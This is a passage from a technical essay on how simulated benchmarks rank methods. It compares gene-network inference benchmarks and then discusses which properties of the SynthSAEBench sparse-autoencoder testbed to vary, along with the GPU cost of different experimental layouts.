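| Zscore | 0.140 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| GeneNet | 0.140 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| MutRank | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| GENIE3 | 0.024 | 0.134 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.069 |
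| CLR | 0.005 | 0.139 | 0.042 | 0.139 | 0.106 |
| MRNET | 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| MRNETB | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| ARACNE | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| C3NET | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

Zscore ties for second place on Rogers and comes last on the other four. Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. It is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Computed from these means, tau is 0.78 between the two GeneNetWeaver networks and 0.42 between the smaller SynTReN network and GeneNetWeaver's *E. coli* network. It is −0.38 between Rogers and the *E. coli* network, so methods that do well on Rogers tend to do badly on the *E. coli* network.

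The type of experiment explains much of the change in rankings. Rogers simulates only knockouts, while Bellot and colleagues generated multifactorial data with the other two simulators. Zscore assumes that every experiment is a knockout. If the knocked-out gene isn't specified, Zscore picks the gene with the lowest reading and links it to the genes that deviate most from their average. In a multifactorial experiment no gene is knocked out, so the links are almost arbitrary. When Bellot and colleagues ran the methods on knockout data from GeneNetWeaver, following the set-up of an earlier review, Zscore was among the best again. The type of experiment therefore affected Zscore's ranking more than the choice of simulator did.

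Bellot and colleagues also varied the noise while keeping the network and the number of experiments fixed. They scaled one part of it, the local noise, to each gene's own variation. On GeneNetWeaver's yeast network without local noise, ARACNE scores 0.163 and CLR scores 0.131. When the local noise is as large as the gene's own variation, CLR scores higher, at 0.032 to ARACNE's 0.011. Both gaps are much larger than chance would likely produce if the scores vary about as much between datasets as in the main comparison, where the standard error of the gap was about 0.004. ARACNE deletes the weakest link in every triangle of genes, and it probably deletes the wrong one more often when noise makes the estimates of link strength less accurate. CLR only rescales the strengths.

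The number of experiments can also reverse a ranking. On the same network, PCIT scores higher than ARACNE with 20 experiments (0.023 to 0.012), but ARACNE scores higher with 800 (0.246 to 0.051).

Bellot and colleagues conclude that CLR performs best overall, based on its ranks across the five networks. But on Rogers, PCIT scores about 35 times as high as CLR. Only one of the five networks comes from Rogers, so a benchmark with more knockout data could easily have had a different overall winner.

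### Which network properties make the task harder

Bhuva, Cursons and colleagues (2019), in *Differential co-expression-based detection of conditional relationships in transcriptional data*, studied the related task of finding pairs of genes whose relationship changes between two conditions. They simulated 812 datasets, each with 150 genes, about 500 samples and between two and eight knockdowns, and then looked for the properties that separated easy datasets from hard ones.

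Bhuva and colleagues did this for a z-score method that compares correlations between the conditions, which is not the knockout method above. The number of regulators upstream of each affected gene had the strongest effect, with more regulators lowering the scores. More knockdowns per dataset and denser networks also lowered them, while correlated regulators and tightly clustered networks raised them. The average level of the regulators, their variance and the balance between the two conditions made no difference within the ranges they tried.

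This analysis gives a useful list of factors to vary, but it covers only one method, so it can't show which factors would change a ranking. That would require repeating the analysis on the difference between two methods' scores.

Bhuva and colleagues found that changing the definition of the true network reversed the ranking of two methods, even though the data stayed the same. They scored each method against three versions of the network. The first contains only direct effects, the second adds indirect effects, and the third also adds pairs of genes that merely share a cause. The z-score method did slightly better than an entropy-based method on the first two versions and worse on the third.

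### BEELINE: methods that depend on time

*Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (2020) introduced BEELINE, which compares 12 methods. BEELINE's developers first used GeneNetWeaver to simulate six small networks that should make cells develop along recognizable paths, for example by splitting into two types. They saw no such paths in the output, so they wrote BoolODE, which turns a truth table for each gene into equations like those above and adds noise.

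BEELINE has three kinds of data:

- The synthetic data come from those six networks, which are artificial and have between 6 and 18 genes.
- The curated data come from four published models of real processes, such as the development of blood cells. BoolODE generated these data too.
- The experimental data come from five studies of human and mouse cells, with reference networks from biological databases.

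Eight of the methods require a value for how far each cell has progressed along its path. An instrument measures a cell only once, so researchers estimate this progress from the expression data and call the estimate pseudotime. SINCERITIES, for example, uses changes in regulators during one time window to predict changes in their targets during the next.

On the synthetic data, SINCERITIES had the highest median AUPR on four of the six networks, and SCRIBE and SINGE, which also use time, were close behind overall. On the curated data, all three scored close to guessing. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, which don't use time, led on both the curated and the experimental data.

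BoolODE produced both the synthetic and the curated data, so a change of simulator can't explain why the methods that won on the synthetic data failed on the curated data. The networks were different, though, and the methods received each cell's true simulation time with the synthetic data but pseudotime from a program called Slingshot with the curated data. To check whether the change in times mattered, the BEELINE team shuffled the times for the synthetic networks. Scores generally fell as the shuffling increased, and they fell most for SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE.

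That is good evidence that errors in pseudotime contributed to the drop, because the networks stayed the same, but it doesn't show how much of the drop they explain. Measuring that would also require giving the methods the true times on the curated networks, most of which have several branching paths and might be difficult for these methods anyway.

The ranking also varied among the curated networks. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 scored more than 2.5 times as high as guessing on a model of the spinal cord. On a model of the brain's cortex, none of the three beat guessing, and only four of all 12 methods did. The BEELINE team suspects that the methods did poorly there because the network is dense.

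Doing well on both kinds of simulated data doesn't guarantee doing well on experimental data. PPCOR, which uses partial correlations, was among the top five methods on each kind of simulated data but only slightly better than guessing on the experimental data. The BEELINE team suspects dropout is the cause, since PPCOR's scores also fell moderately when they added dropout to the curated data.

### GRouNdGAN: a simulator trained on real cells

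*GRouNdGAN* (Zinati, Takiddeen and Emad, 2024) presents a simulator that learns its equations from data. The user supplies a gene network and a set of real cells. One neural network learns to produce realistic levels of the transcription factors. For each remaining gene, a small neural network receives only the levels of that gene's regulators and some random noise, and outputs the gene's expression. Another network, the critic, estimates how far the simulated cells are from the real ones, and training reduces that distance. Two more networks are trained to predict the transcription factors' levels from the other genes, which keeps the small networks from using only the noise.

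The simulated cells look realistic. A classifier separated simulated immune cells from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, close to guessing. For SPARSim, an older simulator that doesn't use a network, the AUROC was 0.95.

Zinati and colleagues then ranked eight methods, seven of them from BEELINE, on simulated bone marrow cells. These seven ranked in the same order as on BEELINE's curated data, except that LEAP and SCODE swapped places. Kendall's tau is 0.90, since 20 of the 21 pairs kept their order. SINCERITIES, which led on BEELINE's synthetic data, was again among the weakest.

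Zinati and colleagues explain BEELINE's reversal by noting that BoolODE doesn't use real cells as a reference, and that its users choose the parameters themselves and can easily produce unrealistic data. This may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because SINCERITIES had already failed on the curated data, which also came from BoolODE. The simple networks and the perfect knowledge of time are better explanations, and the shuffling test directly supports the one about time.

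Their criticism of SERGIO is that the noise it adds can hide the relationships that the methods are supposed to find. SERGIO generates clean data from the network, then adds technical noise until the result resembles real cells. Methods did score close to guessing on this noisy data. A simulator can thus look more realistic but become less useful for ranking methods, since they all score near chance.

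GRouNdGAN has its own biases. For the ranking, Zinati and colleagues ran GRNBoost2 on the real cells, took its top ten regulators for each gene, and built the odd-numbered ones into the simulated network. GRNBoost2 was also one of the methods they compared, so this type of method can detect the links they chose. PIDC still came first, which suggests the advantage was small, but choosing the links another way would be a better test. The simulator also allows only two layers, with transcription factors regulating other genes but not each other. Its networks contain no cascades, the pattern that caused trouble for the knockout methods in GeneNetWeaver.

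### What benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do differently

Some newer benchmarks rely less on simulated data. In *scPRINT*, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network pretrained on more than 50 million cells with other methods, mainly on real cells of 26 types from the kidney, retina and colon. They checked whether the inferred links appear in Omnipath, a database of about 90,000 known connections, and whether known transcription factors and cell-type markers stand out in the inferred network. The methods' agreement with Omnipath varied greatly between cell types and datasets, so real data don't produce one stable ranking either.

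Kalfon and colleagues also ran one simulated test, using SERGIO and a network from the RegNetwork database. Only scPRINT recovered a meaningful part of the network. They suggest that scPRINT may have learned common gene connections during pretraining that are also in RegNetwork. If so, it had the same kind of advantage as a pretrained causal discovery method tested on data similar to its training data. A simulated network with invented genes would remove this advantage, but it would also prevent scPRINT from using knowledge that it could legitimately use on real cells.

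Other teams have made the simulated tests easier to vary. *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference* (2025) lists GRNbenchmark, a web server that offers datasets at several noise levels. GeneSNAKE, from 2026, lets users set the strength of each knockdown, choose among three noise models and make cascades rarer in the networks it generates. Someone could use it to test Schaffter and colleagues' explanation by changing the number of cascades while holding the size and density of the network fixed. In *A Dataset of Benchmark Boolean Models for Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026), Hotstegs, Llano and Kestler worry that picking network models ad hoc may introduce bias, and they build a standard set from patterns observed in animals, bacteria, fungi and plants.

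### Can incomplete reference networks explain the disagreement?

One could object that the experimental reference networks are wrong, rather than the simulators. These networks have serious gaps and errors. BEELINE's references come from databases of functional associations, regulatory links and protein binding sites. Uzun explains that binding data show where a transcription factor attaches to DNA but not which gene it regulates. Databases usually link the factor to nearby genes, although its real target may be far away. STRING, which supplies the functional associations, describes a whole organism, but gene regulation differs between tissues.

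But errors in a reference don't necessarily change a ranking. Suppose a share p of a method's predicted links is real. The reference contains a share c of those real links and, by mistake, a share f of the false ones. The method's measured precision is then

cp + f(1 − p) = f + (c − f)p.

This rises with p as long as c is greater than f. If c and f are the same for all methods, the better method still scores higher on average, however incomplete the reference is. With c = 0.4 and f = 0.02, true precisions of 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.134 and 0.096, which are far too low but in the right order.

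Errors can still eliminate the gap between methods if f is close to c. With f = 0.38, the same two methods would score 0.386 and 0.384, and no realistic amount of data would separate them. Something like this may have happened with BEELINE's cell-type-specific networks, where most methods scored close to guessing and none scored more than 1.5 times as high. Some of these networks contain more than half of all possible links, so even a perfect method couldn't have scored twice as high as guessing.

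The order can also reverse if c differs between methods. Suppose the reference contains 70% of the real links that the weaker method finds, perhaps because they involve well-studied genes, but only 40% of those that the stronger one finds. With f = 0.02, the weaker method scores 0.156 and ranks higher. BEELINE's results give some reason to worry about this, because methods generally scored higher against STRING, which includes indirect relationships, than against binding networks of similar density. A method that correctly leaves out indirect links could therefore rank below one that includes them.

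So the objection has some force when a simulated ranking disagrees with an experimental one, as with PPCOR. It doesn't apply to reversals between simulated datasets, where the true network is completely known. ARACNE and CLR changed places when only the noise changed, and SINCERITIES fell from first place to near chance across simulated datasets.

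## Choosing which properties of an interpretability testbed to vary

The gene-network studies could explain a ranking reversal only when they changed one property of the simulator and kept the others fixed. The same test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) requires a testbed with a separate setting for each property. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, has settings for most of the properties that researchers suspect of affecting SAEs. But several of these settings change more than their names suggest because of how the program builds each activation.

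### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The default model has N = 16,384 features in D = 768 dimensions. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1. The program draws the directions at random, adjusts them over 100 optimization steps to reduce their overlap, and then leaves them fixed. It generates each activation in four steps.

**Firing.** The program draws one number gᵢ per feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

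gᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼεⱼ + √δᵢ · ηᵢ

All features share the r = 25 random numbers εⱼ, while ηᵢ is specific to feature i. The weights Fᵢⱼ, drawn once with a standard deviation of s = 0.1, determine how strongly each feature responds to the shared numbers. Setting δᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ² keeps the variance at 1. Features with similar weights tend to get high numbers at the same time.

Feature i fires if gᵢ exceeds τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and pᵢ is the firing probability the user specified. A feature with p = 0.4 fires when gᵢ is above 0.25, and one with p = 0.0005 fires when gᵢ is above 3.29. By default, the probabilities follow a power law in the feature's rank i, i^(−0.5), rescaled to run from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

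When a feature fires, its magnitude is cᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ), where ξᵢ is another normal random number. The mean μᵢ falls from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and σᵢ varies across features, with an average of about 0.6.

**Hierarchy.** The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. It sets a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so "golden retriever", a child of "dog", can fire only when "dog" does. If several children of one parent fire, the program keeps one at random, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call mutual exclusion. It then multiplies the child's magnitude by the parent's magnitude divided by the parent's mean, so a stronger "dog" activation produces a stronger "golden retriever" activation.

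**Sum.** The activation is a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b, where b is a fixed vector of length 0.5. The SAE receives only a.

The model's L0, the average number of features active at once, is 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model presumably has fewer latents than the model has features. The 4,096 most frequent features have an L0 of about 25.

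| Factor | Default | Range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (D) | 768 | 256 to 1,536 |
| Firing probabilities | 0.0005 to 0.4 | all multiplied by a number below 1, such as 0.5 |
| Correlation scale (s) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Correlation rank (r) | 25 | 1 to 100, with s = 0.075 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, 4 children per parent, depth 3 | 128 trees, 2 children per parent, depth 6 |
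| Spread of magnitudes (σ) | differs by feature, about 0.6 | 0.5 to 10, the same for all features |
| Nonlinearity | none | none |

Few of the defaults come from measurements. One exception is the average activation length, 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Matching this length doesn't determine how many features are active or how large their magnitudes are. The length of a sum of nearly perpendicular vectors is about √L0 times their typical magnitude, where L0 is the number of active features. The defaults give √34 × 4.8 ≈ 28, but a model with 100 active features of magnitude 2.8 would also have activations of length 28.

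### Width and superposition

An SAE's encoder usually measures how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation onto one direction. This is exact only if the feature directions are perpendicular. In superposition they overlap, so every projection also includes some contribution from other active features. Making the model narrower increases this interference.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap by finding each feature's largest cosine with any other feature, ignoring sign, and averaging over features. The cosine between two random directions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. The largest of N such draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from zero, so

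largest cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / D).

For 16,384 features, ln N is 9.70. The formula gives √(19.4/768) = 0.16 for the default model and √(19.4/256) = 0.28 at 256 dimensions. The simplified formula in the SynthSAEBench paper omits the factor of 2 and gives 0.11 for the default, which is too low.

The paper also gives the exact distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions, which is Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2). If F_D is its cumulative distribution, the chance that a feature has no cosine above x with any of the other N − 1 features is [F_D(x²)]^(N−1). Under this law, a feature's largest cosine averages 0.15 for the default model, which matches the value Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. The table gives the results of both calculations for two other widths and for the toy model of Korznikov and colleagues.

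| Testbed | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Largest cosine, exact law | √(2 ln N / D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, widest | 16,384 | 1,536 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| SynthSAEBench, default | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| SynthSAEBench, narrowest | 16,384 | 256 | 64 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Toy model | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The toy model is far more crowded than any SynthSAEBench variant, even though it has half as many features per dimension as the narrowest. Features per dimension is a misleading measure of crowding because crowding depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. SynthSAEBench would have to shrink to about 125 dimensions to be as crowded as the toy model.

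The largest cosine measures a feature's overlap with only one other feature, but the encoder receives interference from all the active features at once. If L0 features are active, each with magnitude m and a random direction, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about m√(L0/D). Divided by m, this is 0.21 in the default model, 0.36 at 256 dimensions and 0.45 in the toy model. The formula doesn't depend on N, so adding features increases the typical interference only if more of them are active at once. Adjusting the directions can't reduce it much, because with these numbers of features and dimensions, no arrangement could lower the average squared cosine by more than about 5%.

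The range for overlap is fairly easy to set because researchers know exactly how many dimensions a real model has. Google's Gemma-2-2b has 2,304, so under the exact law its largest cosine would be 0.09 with 100,000 features and 0.13 with a billion. Even extreme uncertainty about the number of features therefore matters little. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to estimate an effective number of features from SAE activations, which could narrow the range further. This all assumes that real features point in nearly random directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives some support for this assumption by predicting that typical overlaps in strongly superposed models shrink in proportion to 1/√D, as they do for random directions.

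### Sparsity and firing frequency

An SAE's designer has to decide how many latents may be active on average, and the right number depends on the L0 of the model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, with an L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 blended correlated features into the same latents and reached a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE given the correct directions and the same limit of 5 had a higher error, 4.88, so training favors wrong latents when the limit is too low.

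The same paper gives a rough estimate of L0 for real models. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs were best at representing known concepts with a few latents when their L0 was around 200. This is the best L0 for an SAE with 32,768 latents, not a count of the model's features, but few other numbers are available. With an L0 of 200 in 2,304 dimensions, the relative interference in Gemma-2-2b would be √(200/2,304) = 0.29, compared with 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The default testbed therefore probably has closer neighbors than Gemma-2-2b but less total interference. A variant with 1,024 dimensions and an L0 of about 90 would match both of Gemma's estimated values, if Gemma has a billion features.

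Sparsity and superposition are hard to vary separately. Halving all firing probabilities lowers L0 from 34 to about 17, which reduces the relative interference from 0.21 to 0.15, the same reduction as doubling the number of dimensions, D, would give. It also reduces the length of the activations from 28 to about 20. Scaling D by the same factor as L0 changes sparsity without changing the interference, but it somewhat changes the largest cosine.

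The distribution of firing frequencies matters as well as their sum. An SAE is trained to reduce its average error, and it may ignore a rare feature because that feature contributes little to the average. In SynthSAEBench, the specified probability of the most frequent feature is 800 times that of the rarest. Korznikov and colleagues used a range of about 20,000 to 1 in the setting where TopK recovered less than half of the features. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether SAEs learn consistent features, imitates the frequencies of real language with a power law whose exponent is 1.05 up to rank 40,000 and 30 beyond it. SynthSAEBench uses a much flatter power law with an exponent of 0.5, so a sweep from 0.5 to a little over 1 would cover both 0.5 and 1.05.

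Researchers can also look at how often the latents of real SAEs fire. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses public frequencies for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma models, to study latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. About 15 of SynthSAEBench's features fire that often. However, the frequencies of an SAE's latents add up to its L0, which its designer chose, so a single SAE can't show how often the model's own features fire. It would be better to fit the exponent on many SAEs and use the spread of the results as the range. The SAEs released with SAEBench, a benchmark on real language models, would suit this. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they cover seven types of SAE, three widths and six sparsity levels on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

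### Correlation strength and rank

An SAE is more likely to use one latent for several features when those features are correlated, especially if it has too few latents or too low an L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, when the L0 was too low, each latent mixed in other features correlated with its main one, with a positive or negative sign matching the correlation. Varying the correlation therefore tests how well a method keeps features separate when merging them would improve reconstruction.

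In SynthSAEBench, s controls the strength of the correlations, while the rank r affects both their strength and how many independent patterns they can form. The correlation between the numbers gᵢ and gₖ of two features is Σⱼ FᵢⱼFₖⱼ, a sum of r random products, and its standard deviation across pairs is s²√r, which is 0.05 by default. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the rank from 1 to 100 with s fixed at 0.075, the standard deviation rose tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.056. They found almost no effect and explained it by saying that rank doesn't change the strength. Because both properties changed, their result suggests that neither matters much in this range, unless two effects cancelled out. Making s proportional to r^(−1/4) would keep the strength constant as the rank varies. For a standard deviation of 0.05, s would be 0.22 at rank 1, 0.10 at rank 25 and 0.07 at rank 100.

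Another problem is that about half of the sweep of s from 0 to 0.25 has no effect at rank 25. The δᵢ must stay positive, so the program shrinks the whole table of weights if any δᵢ would fall below 0.01. This happens once s exceeds roughly 0.126, and with the same random seed, every larger value produces exactly the same model. The strongest correlations the sweep reaches have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

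These numbers are correlations between the gᵢ, before the threshold. If two features each fire 1% of the time and their gᵢ have a correlation of 0.05, they fire together about 40% more often than chance, but the correlation between their firings is only 0.004. Someone who measures correlations between firings in a real model must convert them to correlations between the gᵢ before using them to set s.

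Correlations can be measured from text without an SAE. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which ones appear in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Words are only a stand-in for features, and longer blocks would produce different correlations, but repeating the measurement with several block lengths would give a defensible range.

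They trained small networks to compress these word records and found that words that often appear together get overlapping directions, particularly when the compression is strong or the training penalizes large weights. This overlap can help because "December", when present, contributes a little to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is often present too. SynthSAEBench leaves out this link between correlation and direction. It draws its directions without regard to the correlations, so two features that often fire together are no closer than any other pair.

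A variant could add this coupling by giving each random direction an extra component computed from the feature's weights Fᵢⱼ. Features with similar weights would then point in similar directions. The size of the extra component would be a new factor, currently set to zero. The coupling would probably make correlated features harder to separate. It would also increase overlap, so the variant would need to be compared with one that has the same overlap between unrelated features.

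### Hierarchy and its depth

Hierarchy among features can cause a different problem in an SAE, called feature absorption. Because "golden retriever" never fires without "dog", the SAE can store both directions in the "golden retriever" latent and leave the "dog" latent inactive on golden retrievers. This uses one fewer active latent, but the "dog" latent no longer detects all dogs.

Matryoshka SAEs counter it by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The default trees have 128 roots, 512 features at the second level and 2,048 at the third. The match may be a coincidence, since all these numbers are powers of two, but it could help Matryoshka SAEs. The variant with deeper trees doesn't rule this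 out because it also has 128 roots. A variant with 50 or 400 roots would test this better.

Adding hierarchy also changes how often features fire. Suppose a parent fires 20% of the time and its child should fire 10% of the time. Drawing the child independently at 10% and then deleting it whenever the parent is inactive would make it fire only 2% of the time. SynthSAEBench corrects for this by dividing the child's probability by the parent's, which gives 50%. It also multiplies the probability by 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ/p_parent, summing over the child's siblings, to make up for firings lost to mutual exclusion.

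This compensation can't always work. If the parent has four such children, their rates should add up to 40%, but at most one child can fire each time the parent does, so the total can't exceed 20%, an average of at most 5% per child. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the software's documentation, warns that full compensation may be impossible, especially with mutual exclusion.

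In the default model, the feature ranked 100th has a specified rate of about 3.8%, while its four children have rates of about 1.5% each, or 6% in total. The children cannot reach that total if they are mutually exclusive and fire only when their parent does. Over the whole model, the specified rates add up to about 59, but the measured L0 is 34, and mutual exclusion probably explains most of the gap. Switching off the hierarchy and leaving the other settings alone would therefore raise L0 from 34 to about 59 and increase interference. Isolating the effect of hierarchy requires generating samples, measuring how often each feature fires, and using those rates for the version without hierarchy.

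Depth can't change on its own either. A forest of T trees with B children per parent and depth h contains T(B^(h+1) − 1)/(B − 1) features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) confirms that the default has 128 × 85 = 10,880. The deeper variant halved the number of children per parent and has 128 × 127 = 16,256 features, which raised the share of features in trees from 66% to 99%. Using 86 trees instead of 128 would have kept the share at about 67% but changed the number of roots.

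Hierarchy is also linked to frequency. The program fills the trees from the top down in order of frequency, so the 10,880 most frequent features are all in trees and the other 5,504 are all rare. An SAE with 4,096 latents gains little from learning any feature outside a tree. If a method does well on the default model, we can't tell whether it handles hierarchy well or just learns frequent features well. A variant with some frequent features outside the trees would help separate these explanations.

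Real models offer little guidance on how deep a testbed's feature hierarchy should be. Researchers could count pairs of SAE latents in which one fires only when the other does, but absorption hides these pairs by stopping the general latent from firing alongside the specific one. Supervised probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, avoid this problem but cover only hierarchies that people have thought to label. With labels for "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", for example, researchers can check whether the model represents all three and whether their strengths rise and fall together.

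The parent's strength affects the child's magnitude only when an optional setting is on. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports SynthSAEBench experiments with this setting off, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the default model.

### Spread of magnitudes

An encoder has to distinguish weak firings from interference. In the default model, the interference on any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1, while most firings have a magnitude between 4 and 5, so most firings are easy to tell from interference. A larger σ produces more weak firings, which causes the most trouble for methods that apply a threshold, because a low threshold lets in interference and a high one misses weak firings.

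Above a certain point, increasing σ also removes firings, because the program replaces negative magnitudes with zero. With a mean of 4.5 and σ = 10, the highest value Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, this happens 33% of the time. The average magnitude still rises from 4.5 to 6.6, even counting the zeros. Features deep in a tree lose the most firings. A feature at depth 3 needs a positive draw for itself and for each of its three ancestors, which happens only about a fifth of the time. Sweeping σ therefore also changes L0 and the length of the activations. Anyone running such a sweep should count a feature as active only when its magnitude is above zero, because no method can detect a firing that contributes nothing to the activation.

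Korznikov and colleagues use a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive magnitudes. With such a distribution, one can increase the spread without changing the mean or the firing rate. The length of the activations would still grow somewhat, since large magnitudes contribute disproportionately to it.

Turning on the hierarchy also increases the spread of feature magnitudes, because each child's magnitude includes the fluctuations of all its ancestors. If all features start with the same relative spread, a feature at depth 3 ends up with about twice the relative spread of a root.

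Supervised probes could supply a realistic range for σ. A researcher could train a probe on a labelled concept and measure the activations' projections onto its direction when the concept is present. These projections include interference, which inflates their spread. The variance of the projections on inputs without the concept is roughly the amount to subtract.

### Nonlinearity

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction, but some concepts in real models are not. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, cite the days of the week, which a model can arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. They derive what different SAEs assume about the data from the shape of the region in which a latent is active:

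- ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. They can activate more latents for a concept that needs more dimensions.
- TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle, which allows for some curved boundaries. But they activate the same number of latents on every input, so they assume that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

Nonlinearity should therefore be split into at least two factors. Adding features with more dimensions should hurt TopK more than JumpReLU, while making the boundaries between concepts more curved should hurt JumpReLU more. If a variant changed both at once, the effects could cancel out and leave the ranking unchanged.

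One can vary the number of dimensions per feature with the data model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), which replaces the sum of directions with a = Σᵢ Sᵢfᵢ. Sᵢ contains the basis vectors of feature i's subspace, and fᵢ is a point in that subspace. A feature that is a circle of radius c contributes c(u cos θ + v sin θ), where u and v are perpendicular directions and θ is a new random angle each time the feature fires. In SynthSAEBench, a custom function could do this by changing the magnitudes before the program adds up the directions. The factor to vary would be the share of features that are circles, starting at zero.

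The usual scores don't work on a circle. In experiments on points from a single circle, SAEs could lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. The circle has no planted directions for these latents to match, so MCC would be low even though the solution is sensible. Scoring only the ordinary features avoids this problem and keeps the metric the same in all variants.

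Chanin makes the concepts nonlinear and leaves the features unchanged. A model might have separate features for capital and lowercase L, while a person looks for the concept "letter L", which is present if either feature is. Chanin therefore tests SAEs on concepts that combine planted features with "and" and "or". A researcher can vary the number of features per concept without changing the activations, so this is the only factor here that can be varied without side effects.

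### Setting ranges when the true values are unknown

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know realistic values for a language model, so their default model is one guess among many. There is no more reason to trust a ranking on it than a ranking on another plausible variant.

The width of each factor's range should depend on how well the factor can be measured. The number of dimensions and the length of the activations can be measured exactly. Estimates of L0, firing frequencies and magnitudes are rough and depend on the SAE or the probe, so the ranges should cover all the estimates with some margin. There is hardly any evidence about the depth of hierarchies, the coupling between correlation and direction, or the share of nonlinear features. Ranges for these factors can start at zero and continue until every method scores near chance, where differences between methods stop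 being informative.

Measurements on real models can also rule out combinations of settings. A variant is a poor imitation if its activations are much longer than the real model's or vary along far fewer dimensions, even if each setting is plausible on its own. Passing these checks doesn't make a variant correct. The model with 34 strong features and the one with 100 weak ones have activations of the same length, so length can't distinguish them and both should stay in the comparison.

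If the ranking of methods is the same across a factor's whole range, not knowing the factor's true value is harmless. If two methods swap places within the range, the point where they swap shows how precisely the factor must be measured to choose between them. For example, in a testbed as wide as Gemma-2-2b, the current L0 estimate of about 200 would be too rough if the methods swapped at 150, but good enough if they swapped at 20.

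## Laying out the runs and holding tuning and metrics fixed

After choosing the factors and their ranges, researchers have to decide which combinations of settings to run. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they rarely have enough compute to run them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso need 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), to train one SAE on 200 million samples. Assuming 17.5 minutes a run, the table gives the GPU time for four layouts of a study with five architectures, five seeds, and five factors at four levels each.

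| Layout | Variants | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 16 | 400 | 117 |
| Full factorial, lowest and highest levels only | 32 | 800 | 233 |
| Random or Latin-hypercube sample | 60 | 1,500 | 438 |
| Full factorial, all four levels | 1,024 | 25,600 | 7,467 |

Every variant takes 25 runs, assuming one sparsity target per variant and no tuning. Chanin later trained SAEs at seven sparsity targets, and each run took 20 to 30 minutes. Using seven targets here would multiply every total by seven.

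### One factor at a time

In this layout, researchers start from a default variant and move one factor at a time through its other levels, keeping the rest at their defaults. Five factors with three other levels each give 15 variants, plus the default. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso organized their sweeps this way. If the ranking changes, the cause is easy to trace, except where a SynthSAEBench setting has side effects.

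The layout can't detect interactions between factors. Suppose method A's lead over method B depends on correlation and superposition as follows:

| | Low superposition | High superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Low correlation | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| High correlation | +0.05 | −0.05 |

If you start from the top-left cell and change one factor at a time, you run only three of the four cells and conclude that A always wins. Something similar could happen with real SAEs. Correlation pushes an SAE to merge two features and superposition makes them harder to tell apart, so a method might handle either one but not both.

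Some reversals are predictable without running the changes together. If correlation alone cuts A's lead from 0.05 to 0.02, and superposition alone does the same, the two together should bring it to −0.01 if their effects are additive. Reporting the size of each lead, not only which method won, makes such predictions possible.

Also running every pair of non-default settings would show all the two-factor interactions around the default. That takes 106 variants, 2,650 runs and 773 GPU-hours. But every variant would still have at least three factors at their defaults, and SynthSAEBench's defaults are mostly guesses.

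### Full factorial

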